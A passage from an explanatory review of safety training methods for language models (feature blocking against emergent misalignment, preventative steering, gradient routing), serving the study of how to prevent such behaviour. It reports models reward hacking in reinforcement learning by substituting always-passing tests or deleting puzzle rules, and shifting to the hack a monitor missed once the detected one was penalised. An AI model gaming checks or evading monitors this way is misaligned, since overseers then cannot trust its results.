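Brief suppression had the opposite effect from permanent suppression. When syntactic attention was suppressed for 3,000 steps and then allowed to form, it formed sooner and more strongly than usual. The loss was also slightly lower, although this advantage was no longer statistically significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to a competing strategy. In the suppressed models, the loss turned downwards early, at about 6,000 steps, which suggests that they had started to use another source of information.

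The results depended heavily on when the researchers lifted the penalty. Lifting it during that early turn produced the worst models of all. When they lifted it well afterwards, syntactic attention never made its usual jump. A block can therefore still have effects after it is removed, because what the model learns in the meantime may keep the blocked behaviour from developing.

### Blocking the features behind misalignment

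In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) applied the idea to emergent misalignment, where harmful behaviour learned from narrow fine-tuning spreads to unrelated questions. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gave no misaligned answers to the test questions before fine-tuning. After one pass through 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, 40 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

The aim was for the model to learn only the bad financial advice. This is a demanding test because the behaviour to keep and the behaviour to block are very similar.

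The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break down the residual stream after layer 20 of 32 into about 131,000 features. They then compared the original model with the misaligned one on 44 prompts and narrowed the features down in three steps:

1. They measured how far each feature's average activation had moved, and kept the 250 that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They pushed the original model along each feature's direction to see whether misalignment appeared, and pushed the misaligned model the other way to see whether it receded. About 80 features with the largest combined effects went through.
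3. They repeated this at a range of strengths and ranked the features by their effect at the greatest strength that left no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent. The top 20 became the blocked set.

Fine-tuning then started again from the original model, with an extra penalty:

L_total = L_SFT + λ × L_block

L_block = average over answer tokens of [ Σ_(k in K⁺) max(0, z_k − z_k^base)² + Σ_(k in K⁻) max(0, z_k^base − z_k)² ]

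L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, and z_k is the activation of feature k. A frozen copy of the original model processes the same text to give z_k^base. K⁺ contains the features that rose with misalignment, and K⁻ contains those that fell. If a K⁺ feature has an activation of 2 in the frozen copy, an activation of 5 adds a penalty of 9, while an activation of 1 adds none. Fine-tuning can still change everything else in the model without penalty.

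On 29 new questions, a λ of 1,000 cut misalignment from 40 to 21 per cent with hardly any incoherent answers. A λ of 100,000 cut it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent. With the layers after layer 20 frozen, misalignment fell from 38 to 3 per cent, while incoherence stayed close to its usual level.

The 20 features came from the model fine-tuned on bad financial advice, but blocking them also worked for other fine-tuning data. Averaged over six domains, blocking with λ = 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93 per cent. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and success at giving the intended bad advice fell by 4.1 per cent in relative terms. A set of 42 features did even better, but the paper gives conflicting figures for the increase in success at the intended task, with 25 per cent in one passage and 40 per cent in others.

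Controls support the choice of features. Blocking 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and blocking the 20 that had moved furthest reduced it only partly. Randomly reassigning features between K⁺ and K⁻ also made blocking less effective.

Misalignment dropped sharply when Ustaomeroglu and Qu enlarged the set of blocked features from 10 to 13, but blocking only the three added features had little effect. One possible explanation is that the features can substitute for each other, so blocking works only when it covers enough of them.

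### How the misalignment came back

All these results come from a single pass through the fine-tuning data. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. At λ = 3,000, about 32 per cent of answers were misaligned after two passes. L_block stayed near zero throughout, so the model had not reactivated the blocked features.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu consider three explanations. The features might have changed meaning during training, so the penalty no longer applied to the intended behaviour. The layers up to layer 20 might have learned to express misalignment through other features. Or the later layers, which the penalty does not reach, might have rebuilt the misalignment.

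They think the first is unlikely, because the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well. This is weak evidence, since good reconstruction does not show that each feature still means the same thing. The evidence against the third is stronger. Misalignment returned even when the later layers were frozen, so those layers did not need to change.

In another test, the researchers overwrote the relapsed model's layer-20 vector for each new token with the original model's vector for the same text. No misaligned answers remained, although the later layers kept their fine-tuned weights. The later layers therefore depended on something from the earlier layers to produce those answers. The test does not identify the features responsible, because overwriting the whole vector removed every change that fine-tuning had made to it.

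Repeating the feature search gives more specific evidence for rerouting. Comparing the relapsed model with the original revealed a new set of 20 features that could induce and repair misalignment. Their average score was 14, compared with 24 for the first set. Blocking 100 features from both searches kept misalignment lower throughout the longer training.

However, the second block also contained five times as many features as the first, and blocking more features generally reduced misalignment more. Blocking 100 features, all from the first search, would show whether the newly found ones caused the larger reduction.

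### Supplying the trait during training

Blocking a feature may push training towards a substitute. An alternative is to remove the model's reason for learning the trait. Preventative steering, proposed in 2025 together with persona vectors (directions for character traits), does this by adding the trait's direction to the activations only during fine-tuning. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model then doesn't need to shift in that direction to fit the data.

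Suppose fitting the data requires a component of 5 along the direction, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary fine-tuning has to add 4. If the experimenter adds those 4 by steering during training, training has nothing left to add, and the component returns to 1 once the steering stops.

In practice, the protection is partial. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that encourage sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the models showed the trait at rates of 89 to 100 per cent. The table gives the rates at the highest steering strength.

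| Model | Sycophancy | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 60% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights | 76% | 70% |

The steering also changed behaviour it was not meant to affect. In the smaller Qwen model, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests on one safety test from 72 to 4 per cent, a much larger change than it made to hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had probably weakened the model's refusals, and the steering counteracted that. With sycophancy, the models became safer on some safety tests but not on others. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

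Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that their penalty reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did, for a similar loss of performance on the intended task. Neither study fine-tuned a steered model again after removing the vector. The vector leaves nothing in the weights to resist such training, so a second round on the same data without the vector would presumably teach the model the trait.

### Confining a behaviour to a removable part

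Gradient routing lets the network learn the unwanted material, but only in a part that the experimenter can delete. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced it as a set of masks on the training updates. In its simplest form, an example changes a weight w by

Δw = −η × m × ∂L/∂w

where η is the learning rate and m is 1 if that example may change that weight and 0 if it may not. The network still computes its predictions with all its parts.

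In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million weights and directed the updates for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small group of MLP neurons in the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons worsened the model's predictions on all text. Brief retraining on ordinary text and then on two virology passages repaired most of the damage, but the loss on virology stayed 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The virology gap hardly shrank when the researchers left the 20 tokens out of the calculation, so the neurons had learned more about virology than those tokens.

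Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Once the removable part has learned something useful, it also contributes to predictions on related unlabelled text. This reduces the remaining error, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. By contrast, a penalty such as BLOCK-EM's leaves the error in place, so training keeps pushing the network towards any way of reducing it.

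Researchers tested later versions more thoroughly to see how well the removal lasts. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to one attention head and 64 MLP neurons per layer. They then deleted those parts, fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology, and counted the steps it took to match an ordinary model's loss on the subject.

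| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to relearn it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after ordinary training | 50 |
| Training without biology articles | 325 |
| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 |
| Gradient routing, then deletion | 350 |

The routed model relearned biology about as slowly as models that had never trained on the articles, which means that little usable biology knowledge remained outside the deleted part. The routed model needed 5 to 6 per cent more computation to reach the same performance on other subjects.

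Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each restricted subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, its own removable module. They trained models with up to 5 billion weights, and deleting a module again resisted a small amount of fine-tuning about as well as leaving out the data. When half the training data had no labels, deletion reduced the models to the level an ordinary model reaches after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent when the labelled texts were filtered out instead. Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation would survive the later training stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many MLPs, called experts. It confines hazardous knowledge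 to experts that a developer can remove.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a penalty with routing in reinforcement learning. Ward, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles by returning a solution and a program that tests it. The model could cheat by substituting a test that always passes or by deleting the rule that it must use each number once. A monitor detected only the substituted tests.

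Penalising the detected cheating eliminated it, but the model learned to delete the rule instead, in about 26 per cent of its answers. Routing left the reward unchanged, but flagged answers updated only a set of added neurons that could later be removed. Because substituting tests was still rewarded, the model learned to do it, and training put little pressure on the model to find the trick of deleting the rule. After the researchers deleted the added neurons, the model cheated in 1.6 per cent of answers, compared with 4.7 per cent before this training. Without routing, adding and then deleting neurons in the same way left the rate at about 22 per cent, so deletion alone is not enough. Preventative steering reduced the cheating but did not eliminate it.

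Routing can fail if what the removable part learns from flagged examples does not carry over to unflagged ones, because the rest of the network can then still learn the unwanted behaviour. Routing also often does worse on the intended task than penalising detected cheating. One possible cause, suggested by Ward and colleagues, is that useful abilities end up in the removable part and are lost when it is removed.

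The four methods differ in what they hold fixed, which largely explains how they fare when training goes on.

| Method | What the experimenter controls | Route left open | Result of more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing syntactic attention | Attention between linked words stays low | Other attention patterns | After a short block, syntactic attention forms; after a long one, it does not make its usual jump |
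| BLOCK-EM | 20 features stay near their original activations | Other features in the same layer | Misalignment returns while the block is still in place |
| Preventative steering | Nothing stays fixed; a constant vector supplies the trait | Any change to the weights | No test after removal of the vector |
| Gradient routing | Chosen examples cannot change most weights | The removable part | Relearning after deletion takes about as long as after data filtering |

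### What a failed block says about the original claim

The return of misalignment shows that a model can become misaligned without Ustaomeroglu and Qu's 20 features, but ordinary fine-tuning may still produce misalignment through them. In the example with two weights, v can eventually produce the full result without u, but it contributes only 1 per cent when u is available.

Blocking the selected features delayed misalignment for most of a training run, while blocking random ones did not. This suggests that the selected features are part of a quicker way to reduce the loss, which training normally favours.

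Finding no delay after a block would count against the original claim, but not decisively. If v in the example had as much weight as u, each would supply half the output in an ordinary run. Holding u at zero would then only double the time to reach 0.9, from 1.15 to 2.3 units, and a difference of that size is easy to miss between checkpoints.

To find out what the first route did, the experimenter has to test the unblocked network. For BLOCK-EM, this would mean measuring the 20 features from the second search in a model that became misaligned when trained without the penalty. If the features were active there and removing them reduced misalignment, that model had been using both routes. If they were inactive, the block probably caused the second route to develop.
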